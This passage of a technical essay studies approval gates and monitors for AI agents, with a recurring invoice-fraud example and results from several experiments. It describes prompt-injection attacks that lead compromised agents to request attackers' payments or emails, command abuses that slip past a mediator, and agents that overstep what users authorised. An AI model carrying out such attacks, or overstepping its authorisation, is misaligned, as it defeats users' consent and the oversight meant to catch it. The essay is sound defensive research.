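An attacker can influence both ℓ and m, so they can pair a harmful θ(a) with a harmless-looking σ. With the remedy, the attacker may still have chosen the account number in θ(a), but the user sees it.

### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures had this problem before agents did. A signing device processes a document's bits, while the signer sees an image of the document on a screen. "What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is the requirement that the two match. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh point out that a signature depends on the computer's integrity as well as the strength of the cryptography. A compromised computer can make people liable for things they never agreed to, or release them from agreements they did make.

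Real systems have lacked the property. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes how Estonians sign documents online through a browser extension. The service provider supplies a hash (a short code computed from the document), and the signer's ID card signs it. The signer cannot check which document the hash came from.

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, argue that nobody ever literally sees what they sign, because a screen shows only one of many possible renderings of the bits. They propose a requirement about meaning instead:

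```
F_S(doc)  ≡  F_V(doc)
```

F_S is everything the signer's computer does to turn the document into a display, F_V is everything the verifier's computer does to display it later, and ≡ means that the two displays have the same meaning. The condition has to hold for every verifier, at any later time and on any system. The displays don't have to look alike. For example, a blurry fax of an order is still valid if it is complete and unambiguous.

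When an agent asks for confirmation, the tool it will call takes the place of the verifier. What the user understands from the confirmation card must therefore match what the call will make the tool do.

A correct rendering doesn't protect the approver if an attacker can cover it with something else. A trusted path prevents this by connecting trusted code to a person through a channel that untrusted software can't draw on, cover or answer. Some hardware wallets, which are small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, send transaction details straight from a secure chip to their own screen, bypassing the software on the computer. Agents often ask for approval in a chat window or terminal that they also write to, so these requests don't have a trusted path.

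### Dynamic linking in European payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) turns a similar idea into law. When a customer authorises an online payment with two-factor authentication, the provider must meet four requirements, known as dynamic linking:

1. The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
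3. The code that the provider accepts corresponds to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage. If the customer authenticates on a general-purpose device such as a phone, the protections must include separate secure execution environments, which isolate the authentication software from other software on the device.

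The regulation doesn't specify how to identify a payee. The European Banking Authority (EBA) answer *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a provider to compute the code from part of the account number, or from none of it, if the four requirements are still met. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the specified payees, but one file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question put to the EBA. The payer is unlikely to read them all, even though the provider can tie the code to every one.

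On 29 October 2026, the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation. The 2018 rule still applies because Parliament has yet to give the text a second reading (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

Dynamic linking would stop the agent from displaying 2093 and paying 4471, but it wouldn't stop a payment to a criminal whose account number the payer saw and accepted.

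### Consent Integrity

Weng adapted these ideas to coding agents, which run commands on a user's computer. A system has Consent Integrity if every consequential action A meets four conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | A trusted mediator, which is software outside the agent, computes the display from A itself and not from the agent's description |
| Faithfulness | The display includes every security-relevant fact about A, such as where it sends data, whether it runs downloaded code and whether it deletes anything permanently, even if the command is disguised |
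| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on, cover or answer the display |
| Binding | No other action runs under the approval |

No system can fully satisfy the faithfulness condition, because some commands run compiled programs whose effects no analyser can work out in advance. Weng therefore defines a weaker property relative to a particular analyser D. The mediator must display every security-relevant fact that D can reliably extract and mark any action that D can't classify as uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same. The goal is to prevent silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs after approval even though the mediator neither displayed the relevant fact nor flagged the action.

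Weng built a prototype of the analyser, the display and the binding. It assumes that there is a trusted path and that the agent can't act without going through the mediator. Weng tested it on two public catalogues written by other people. GTFOBins lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages lists everyday uses of command-line tools.

| | Abuses (GTFOBins) | Ordinary commands (tldr-pages) |
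|---|---|---|
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Prompt that names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt that marks the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

All 133 abuses that passed silently used a tool on the prototype's trust list, which names the tools whose commands may run without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing dangerous. Of these abuses, 85 wrote to scratch directories that the analyser treated as harmless. The list also explains most of the interruptions, since the prototype marked 83.4% of the ordinary commands uninspectable only because their tools weren't on it. A shorter list would let fewer abuses through but interrupt people more often, and a longer one would do the reverse. Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands before they run can adjust this trade-off but can't avoid it.

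The prototype flagged 90.0% of the abuses, but an approver would learn less than that figure suggests. In about two thirds of the flagged cases, the prompt would have shown only that the analyser couldn't explain the command. Ordinary commands got this result more often than abuses did, so it gives an approver little reason for suspicion. The catalogues cover different tools, so this comparison is rough.

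None of the 22 malicious cases that Weng wrote passed silently. Weng gives more weight to the 10.0% result because an earlier version of the prototype also had no silent passes on its own test set, yet missed common abuses.

A payment is much easier to decode than a shell command because `pay` has three named arguments. Trusted code can display 4471 exactly, but the approver can't tell from the number alone who owns the account.

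### Rendering a card from the effect descriptor

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, a gateway that holds an agent's call until someone approves it, normally on a phone. The gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control. It converts the call into an effect descriptor, a complete, standardised record of the action to be run. The descriptor contains the tool, the kind of effect, every argument with its type, every recipient or other target, and details of the session, but not the agent's explanation.

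The gateway then builds an approval card from the descriptor, following these rules:

- It puts values in quotation marks and shows their types.
- It makes invisible characters visible and shortens long values, with a warning and a button to show the rest.
- It keeps argument names that the agent chose in their own section, so they can't pass for the card's own labels.
- It lists every recipient, account and web address in the title and checks whether each recipient is new.
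- It flags any command that contains program code to be run directly.
- It labels the agent's explanation as untrusted and hides it until the approver opens it.

For the Northwind payment, a card on this pattern would look roughly like this:

```
PAY £1,840.00 to account [full number, ending 4471]
Risk: first payment to this account

arg.account      [full number, ending 4471]    (account)
arg.amount       1840.00 GBP                   (amount)
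arg.reference    "Northwind invoice"           (text)

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED)                [closed]
```

The card must also differ whenever the action differs. Writing Δ for a descriptor:

```
card(Δ1) = card(Δ2)    only if    Δ1 = Δ2
```

If two payments produce the same confirmation card, a user who would accept one and refuse the other can't tell them apart, however carefully they read. Kodathala and colleagues observed this failure in a form used by the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The form displays whatever message the tool's server supplies. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both ran after the approver accepted.

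A card that displayed only "ending 4471" would fail this test too. If account numbers have eight digits, 10,000 of them share that ending. The difference between cards also has to appear in something the approver reads. Printing a long checksum of the descriptor on each card would make them all different, but few people would notice a change in it.

### How much a faithful card helped simulated approvers and models

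To test the card, Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDojo. A compromised agent requested the attacker's call while claiming to carry out the user's task. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the approver sees | Approver who compares the display with the task | Approver who believes the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 0.54 | 0.54 |
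| The card, with the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| The card, without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The remaining 0.03 consists of actions the policy allowed without confirmation, such as fetching a web page. The card made no difference to an approver who believed the agent's explanation, so a designer who is unsure how people will read the card has a reason to leave the explanation out.

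Showing only part of the action also let more attacks succeed. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who sometimes overlooks differences, in a test where the agent described its actions honestly. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.20 when the display showed only the payee and amount, and 0.06 when it showed the full card. The short display left out details such as an email's text and extra recipients.

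The approver in the middle column of the table is better than any person could be, because it compares the whole card with the card that the correct call would have produced. A user who typed "pay the Northwind invoice in my inbox" can't make that comparison, because the request contains no account number to check against 4471.

The second experiment used 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. Each model saw the user's request and judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless actions that looked somewhat suspicious. The models caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description alone and 98% with the card, and every model improved.

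The results varied with the kind of attack. The models always caught a hidden extra recipient on the card but never from the description, which contained no sign of one. They caught 96% of web addresses with look-alike letters even from the description, because the agent had repeated the address there. The hardest attacks to catch on the card replaced a value with a plausible alternative, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The models caught 88% of these. The false account in the Northwind email would be harder still, because in the experiment the user's request gave the right value to check against.

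The models refused none of the harmless actions when they read the agent's description, but refused 16% when they read the card. Most of these refusals were an artefact of the test, which used placeholders such as "<report placeholder>" as the text of messages. Of the 103 refusals, 88 gave the placeholder as the reason, and without those the rate would have been about 2%. The artefact can't explain the improvement in catching attacks, because the models would still have caught 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

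No people took part in either experiment. The tests also provide little evidence about the trusted path. A card on the agent's own computer did as well as one on a phone in every AgentDojo test, but no test let the attacker tamper with that computer's display.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues designed their card for agents that operate a web browser. On a web page, even a button's label is untrusted. In one of their test cases, the user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, and a button labelled "Save draft" sends the money. A dialog that takes its text from the label would ask the user to approve saving a draft.

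The system has five parts:

1. It marks everything the model reads from a page as untrusted.
2. Before an action with consequences, trusted code reads the form that the browser is about to submit, including hidden fields, and records the destination, recipient and amount.
3. The browser displays these details in its own interface, outside the page, with "Deny" as the default.
4. Fixed rules assess the risk and mark whether the details came from the user or the page.
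5. When the browser submits the form, the system checks that the recipient and amount are still the approved ones.

The fourth part works by searching the user's instruction for the values:

```
from_page  =  the recipient is an outside party the instruction doesn't mention,
              or the instruction doesn't mention the amount
unasked    =  the instruction doesn't ask for any action with consequences
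elevated   =  from_page or unasked
```

If the risk is elevated, the card marks the action as coming from the page and shows a warning. Otherwise the user can confirm with a single tap.

Irshad and colleagues tested the system on 13 attacks and 11 harmless tasks with five models, for 293 trials in total:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 78% | 80% |
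| Dialog based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card, without marking page text for the model | 0% | 77% |

The paper attributes the whole difference between 72% and 0% to the more faithful display. The experiment can't show that, because the two simulated users follow different rules. The user shown the ordinary dialog refuses only if it contains one of five alarming words, such as "transfer", that doesn't appear in the task. The user shown the card refuses whenever the risk is elevated, without weighing the recipient or the amount, so the card's 0% mostly measures how well the fixed rules and the final check detect these attacks.

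The last row of the table removes only the markers around page text in the model's input. The rules still compare each value with the instruction, so this row doesn't test the origin mark on the card either.

The system didn't block any harmless tasks, but in those tasks either the user had named the recipient and amount, or the form went to the same site with no outside recipient. The Northwind request includes neither the account nor the £1,840 amount. The rules would therefore mark the payment as elevated, and the simulated user would refuse it even if the invoice were genuine.

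### Whether the value or its origin helps more

Suppose the account in the email could be the one on file, a new one that really belongs to Northwind, or a criminal's. The table shows what the user could learn from different displays.

| What the gate displays | The email gives 2093 | Northwind has moved to 4471 | A criminal owns 4471 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | "Pay Northwind" | "Pay Northwind" | "Pay Northwind" |
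| The value | 2093 | 4471 | 4471 |
| The value and its origin | 2093, from an email | 4471, from an email | 4471, from an email |
| The value and the supplier record | 2093, as on file | 4471, but 2093 on file | 4471, but 2093 on file |
| The value and a check of the account holder's name | Name matches | Name matches | Name probably doesn't match |

Seeing the account number helps only a user who remembers that Northwind's account ends in 2093. Seeing its origin gives the user a reason to check the number. But like the label in Microsoft's approval requests, the origin is the same for an honest invoice and a fraudulent one. PerMIT's gate, which displays both the value and its source, has the same limitation.

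A value's origin can matter more than the value itself when the value looks right but comes from the wrong place. In another test by Irshad and colleagues, the user asks the agent to email Sarah, and the page supplies an address that begins with "sarah" but belongs to an attacker's domain. A user who glances at the address may accept it. A mark showing that the address came from the page would be unexpected, because the user meant a Sarah they already know. A similar mark wouldn't surprise the Northwind user, who expects the details to come from an email.

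An origin mark also has to come from trusted code. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that gives a reviewing model the source of every argument and an excerpt from that source. Its instructions include a warning that agents sometimes follow an instruction in a retrieved document and then attribute the value to the user. The system therefore also lists documents that the agent read but didn't cite. Neither the text search of Irshad and colleagues nor integrity labels that follow a value from the inbox to the call rely on the agent's claims. But both would accept 4471 as the user's own if the user had copied it from the email into the request.

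There is little evidence on how approvers use origin marks. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that models respond to written cues about a source but remain partly sensitive to sources that have no authority. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measures how a monitoring model's decision changes when the action and the claim of authorisation stay the same but the note that the claim is unverified is removed. An approver could take a blank as a sign that the value is fine, so a card should display "origin unknown" when it has no record.

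The evidence from people comes from a related task, checking a model's answers against passages from the source documents. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight participants did this and found long passages hard to interpret. One said that highlighting the sentences behind each part of an answer helped a lot. The study didn't involve approving actions or detecting attacks, but it suggests showing the invoice's approver only the line of the email that contains 4471 instead of the whole message.

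The supplier record distinguishes an email that gives 2093 from one that gives 4471, and so does the "first payment to this account" line on the Agent Step-Up card. Neither can distinguish a genuine change of bank from fraud.

Checking the account holder's name can often tell these two cases apart. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust not automation* notes that EU rules already require payment providers to offer "verification of payee" for standard and instant credit transfers. This check compares the payee's name with the account number before the money moves. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the planned Payment Services Regulation would extend the check to transfers the existing rules don't cover and link a failure to verify with refunds and compensation.

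If a similar check covered the Northwind payment, trusted code could request it and show the result on the card. A criminal who had taken over Northwind's mailbox could still put any account number in an invoice, but would also need an account under a name close enough to Northwind's to pass the check.

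## Whether the person's decision carries information

An approval is evidence about a request only to the extent that the approver answers good and bad requests differently. If a user would approve any account number, their approval adds no information, even when the gate accurately displays account 4471.

### The likelihood ratio of an approval

Call a request good if the user would still want it to run after learning all the relevant facts, and bad otherwise. The likelihood ratio of an approval, L, compares how often the approver says yes to each kind:

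```
L  =  P(yes | bad) / P(yes | good)

odds that an approved request is bad  =  L × odds before anyone answered
```

A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), and the second line is Bayes' rule written with odds. If L is 1, an approval leaves the odds unchanged, so it doesn't justify raising a label. L is 1 for someone who approves everything, but also for someone who refuses four in ten requests at random, so frequent refusals don't prove that an approver is paying attention. L is 0 for an approver who never accepts a bad request.

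Suppose that 1% of an agent's requests are bad, and compare two approvers:

```
approver A: says yes to 86.4% of bad requests and 97% of good ones
    L             =  0.864 / 0.97                               ≈  0.89
    P(bad | yes)  =  0.01·0.864 / (0.01·0.864 + 0.99·0.97)      ≈  0.89%

approver B: says yes to 2% of bad requests and 84% of good ones
    L             =  0.02 / 0.84                                ≈  0.024
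    P(bad | yes)  =  0.01·0.02 / (0.01·0.02 + 0.99·0.84)        ≈  0.024%
```

A yes from approver A lowers the probability that a request is bad from 1% to 0.89%. A yes from approver B lowers it from 1% to about 0.025%, but B also refuses 16% of good requests, compared with 3% for A.

These inputs come from different studies. The 86.4% is the share of planted dangerous commands that people approved in an experiment for the AI company Anthropic, and the 97% is the share of all permission prompts that users of its coding agent approve in ordinary work. Approver B's rates come from the language models that read Kodathala and colleagues' approval card. The 1% is an assumption, so the comparison illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't rank people against models.

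Approver A's refusals carry more information than the approvals. A refuses 13.6% of bad requests and 3% of good ones, so a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a bad request as for a good one. Of the requests A refuses, 4.4% are bad.

L also depends on the kind of bad request. A user might always spot a command that wipes a disk but not know which account belongs to Northwind. For a swapped account number, that user's L is 1, whatever their average over all requests. An attacker who can choose the kind of bad request will choose one with a high L, so a low average offers little protection against that attacker.

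### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the user with a classifier as the default reviewer of actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, on most subscription plans. The classifier is a language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the tests behind the decision, including an experiment with human approvers.

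The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved. The classifier then judged the same commands.

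| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Having a person review the commands the classifier let through would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it is based on six refusals, but it does not support the hope that people catch what the classifier misses.

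The testers also got worse over time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If they approved 97% of good requests throughout, L rose from 0.86 to 0.98, which means a late approval was almost no evidence that a command was safe.

The setting limits what the experiment can prove. Testers who have none of their own code or data at stake may take less care than they would at work, and each saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused ordinary commands, so the experiment alone doesn't give a value of L. The company also had a product decision to justify, although the outside vendor recorded the answers. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a payment to a plausible account number is harder to recognise as dangerous.

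Evidence from real use points the same way. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

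### Habituation

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. The rates alone can't establish that, because most prompts concern routine commands that should be approved, and plans may be wrong more often. If only 1% of prompts were bad, a perfect approver would still accept 99%. The testers' results make the reflex explanation more believable because they include requests that nobody should have approved.

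Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reported, but they suggest that neither being careful in general nor knowing the risk makes developers careful when an agent prompts them for approval.

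A user's approval may carry little information partly because of how the agent prompts for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage by agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user couldn't have made an informed choice.

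Habituation also makes past approvals a poor guide to what someone wants. Drawing on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue. A system that learned from a tired user's approvals would approve more.

One remedy in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is batch review, where the agent finishes a unit of work and the user judges all the changes together. This suits edits that the user can still undo, but not payments, because the money would be gone before the user reviewed them.

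### What controlled studies found

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured both halves of L in one experiment. The requests in the experiment were hard to judge in isolation. In one example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

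Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays, with 20 people per display. The values of L follow from the two approval rates.

| What the approver saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | L | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23.4 s |
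| Also the user's original restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to state the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether arranging the facts helped further is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, the volunteers' L was more than ten times as high as approver B's. Every other request they saw was malicious, which keeps people alert, so their L would probably be higher where attacks are rare.

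People do much worse when nothing prompts them to look for an attack. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, to do with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. Each participant did three of nine scenarios under one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

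With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure, and only 2.7% could correctly describe the attack. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who noticed something to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. Technical professionals did no better than others. The study had no runs with an honest agent for comparison, so L can't be calculated from these rates. The paper also reports two inconsistent sets of group sizes for the three warnings.

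The interruption helped most where checking was easy. It raised the share of participants who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the system more because it had displayed warnings. For an invoice, a general warning to be careful is therefore likely to help less than a warning that shows the supplier's recorded account beside the proposed one.

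*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025; CHI 2026) tested human oversight of an agent on manipulative websites. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Every site contained one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. When supervising, they could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task.

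People supervising an agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. For the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80%. But supervisors noticed manipulation less often. They reported none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% for people working alone, and several looked only at what the agent had selected. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. Since every site was manipulative, the results don't show whether supervisors used good judgement or were generally ready to stop.

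In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, in some cases after running generic tests that couldn't have exposed the fault. A false account number is also a silent defect, since the payment goes through normally.

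Confidence is a poor substitute for L in other settings too. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the record of an agent's steps. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Some justified a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

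### When to ask

If attention runs out, a designer can try to spend it at the right moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, another CHI 2026 study, treated confirmation as a scheduling problem. They had watched eight people supervise agents and found a recurring sequence: confirm the result, diagnose the error, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the work. Their model computes the expected time to finish a task if the user last checked step i and next checks step j:

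```
T(i, j)  =  time to confirm step j
          + P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) · T*(j)
          + Σ  P(first error is at step m) ·
            m     [ diagnose steps i+1 to m  +  correct step m
                    +  redo steps m to j  +  T*(m−1) ]
```

The sum runs over m from i+1 to j, and T*(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. An algorithm works backwards from the last step and picks the checkpoints that minimise the total.

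In a simulated environment, 48 participants supervised shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with checks either at the computed points or only at the end. The computed checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. These checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

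The model assumes that a person who checks a step can always tell whether it is right, but that is the question for account 4471. It also counts only time, so a bad payment matters only for the seconds needed to redo it. Finally, it describes an agent's own errors, not an attacker who chooses what to target.

### Asking less often

Labels offer another way to save attention, by identifying calls that need no question. Kolluri and colleagues proposed two measures of how far an agent gets without help. Let v be the number of calls in a task that break the label policy and so need a person:

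```
HITL load  =  the sum of v over all successfully completed tasks
TCR@k      =  the share of all tasks completed successfully with v ≤ k
```

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking anyone.

Their agent, Prudentia, reduces v by planning around the policies. Its planner sees the policy of each tool and the current label of its own context. Before it opens hidden text, it has to explain why that is necessary and list the calls it will make afterwards. It can then avoid reading an email when a tool could use the contents unread, or ask for one endorsement in place of several approvals. The results on AgentDojo with o3-mini were:

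| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on browsing agents, the basic agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.65 approvals per task, depending on the model and site. Prudentia needed none, and no attack succeeded against it. The user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading anything untrusted. The Northwind payment depends on the invoice, so planning can't remove the need for an endorsement there.

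Asking less often saves work, but it stops more bad actions only if people answer the remaining questions better. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, and label checks clear 650 of the good ones. The user answers 350 questions instead of 1,000, and the share of bad ones rises from 1% to 2.9%. An approver who accepts 86.4% of bad requests still lets through 8.6 of the ten on average, the same as before. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% early in a session to 5% late in it. Even if asking less often brought the rate back up to 17%, 8.3 of the ten bad requests would still run, instead of 9.5.

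Even when a filter chooses well which actions to show a person, the person may still decide badly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares human approval of every action, automated review and rules that users write in advance, over a simulated day of agent actions. The automated reviewer sent the user all seven actions that went beyond the task, along with three others. In Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results from 113 participants, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreach when asked.

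### Whether a classifier can endorse

If people detect so little, a designer may have a model give the confirmation instead. The model's approval then depends on text that an attacker may have written, so the approval also seems untrusted.

The design of Claude Code's classifier partly meets this objection. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. With both removed, an attacker's text can reach the classifier only through what the agent puts into a tool call.

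This is close to a checked endorsement, but the classifier also reads earlier tool calls, which the attacker may have influenced and nobody has endorsed. Seip and colleagues' robust endorsement rule would exclude the classifier altogether, because the classifier relies on a model's judgement.

Removing the tool results also removes evidence. In the Northwind case, the classifier would receive the agent's lookup of the supplier record and its proposed payment to 4471, but not the 2093 in the record. It might allow a payment to either account, in which case its L for a swapped account is 1, or block both because the user named neither, which leaves no approval to rely on. Anthropic acknowledges a similar loss when the user never named a particular computing job, because the classifier can't distinguish a job identifier the agent found from one it made up.

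For the errors it can see, the classifier's approvals carry far more information than the testers' did. It works in two stages, a fast filter and then slower reasoning about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user authorised:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Excessive actions missed | L |
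|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 0.07 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 0.17 |

The second stage greatly reduces needless blocks but makes an approval less informative. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 excessive actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

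The classifier was tested separately on deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, provides little evidence about the classifier because, on average, only 0.09% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. With the classifier on, none of 720 attempts succeeded.

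A classifier's approval can therefore support raising the label of a value, if its L is low for the error in question and it reads only what a checked endorsement may read. A decision needs someone who wants the action, so the classifier can only estimate whether the user has already authorised it. If what the user has said doesn't make that clear, as with a payment to an account they have never mentioned, the system has to ask them. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, which catches a stuck agent but not a wrong guess about consent.

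### Authority despite poor detection

A user's right to decide doesn't depend on a low L. The owner of a firm may choose to pay a doubtful invoice to keep a supplier happy, and a classifier's greater accuracy doesn't justify overruling that choice. People can also change their criteria for a good result as the agent works. Participants did so in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and one noticed an error and decided it was acceptable. The researchers expect user review to remain necessary even as models improve.

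Label checks can't fully replace the user either. Kolluri and colleagues claim that these checks can replace people only for security, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may still comply with every policy. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite the results of its own experiment.

Holding users responsible for what they confirm is harder to justify than giving their confirmation authority. Wu and colleagues regard developers as responsible for the code and actions of their agents. But blaming a user for approving one dangerous command among hundreds of prompts doesn't make the next user more likely to catch it, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual displays of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". The designer of a gate that produces so many prompts had more power to prevent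 the mistake than the person clicking through them, and should bear part of the responsibility.

A system can respect the user's authority without treating every approval as evidence that the input is trustworthy. If the user approves a £1,840 payment to account 4471 without checking the account, the gate can allow that payment and still leave 4471 marked as untrusted.

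## Tying an approval to one action and one moment

Suppose the user checks the Northwind invoice on Monday by calling the firm on a known number. They hear that it has changed banks and approve a payment of £1,840 to account 4471, due on Friday. The approval is justified on Monday, but the agent doesn't use it until Friday.

Programmers call this problem the gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. An approval is stale if it remains in force after the facts or context that justified it have changed. Monday's approval can go wrong in three ways.

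| What changes by Friday | Example |
|---|---|
| The action | The agent submits £2,840 instead of £1,840, or submits the payment twice |
| The world | A colleague pays the invoice on Wednesday, so the same £1,840 is no longer owed |
| The agent or its task | The agent acquires a new tool, or moves from drafting payments to sending them |

The gap between approval and action is wider for agents than for people acting on their own decisions. *Guarded Commits* (2026) uses the example of merging a code change on GitHub. The person who approved the merge typically also held the credential that authorised it, which tied the approval to the act. An agent may hold that credential itself while a person reviews the change elsewhere, so the merge can go ahead without the approval. *Guarded Commits* proposes giving the credential only to a separate component that checks the approval first. A log entry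 that reads "Alice approved" is not enough, because it doesn't identify which version of the change or of the policy she approved.

### The Agent Step-Up protocol

Agent Step-Up (ASU), the gateway that builds its approval card from an effect descriptor, addresses changes to the action. Kodathala and colleagues designed it to handle a call as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway. The agent has a session token but no credentials for the bank.
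2. The gateway converts the call into an effect descriptor, Δ, which includes an expiry time. It then computes a digest, h, a short code that changes if any detail of Δ changes.
3. If policy requires approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
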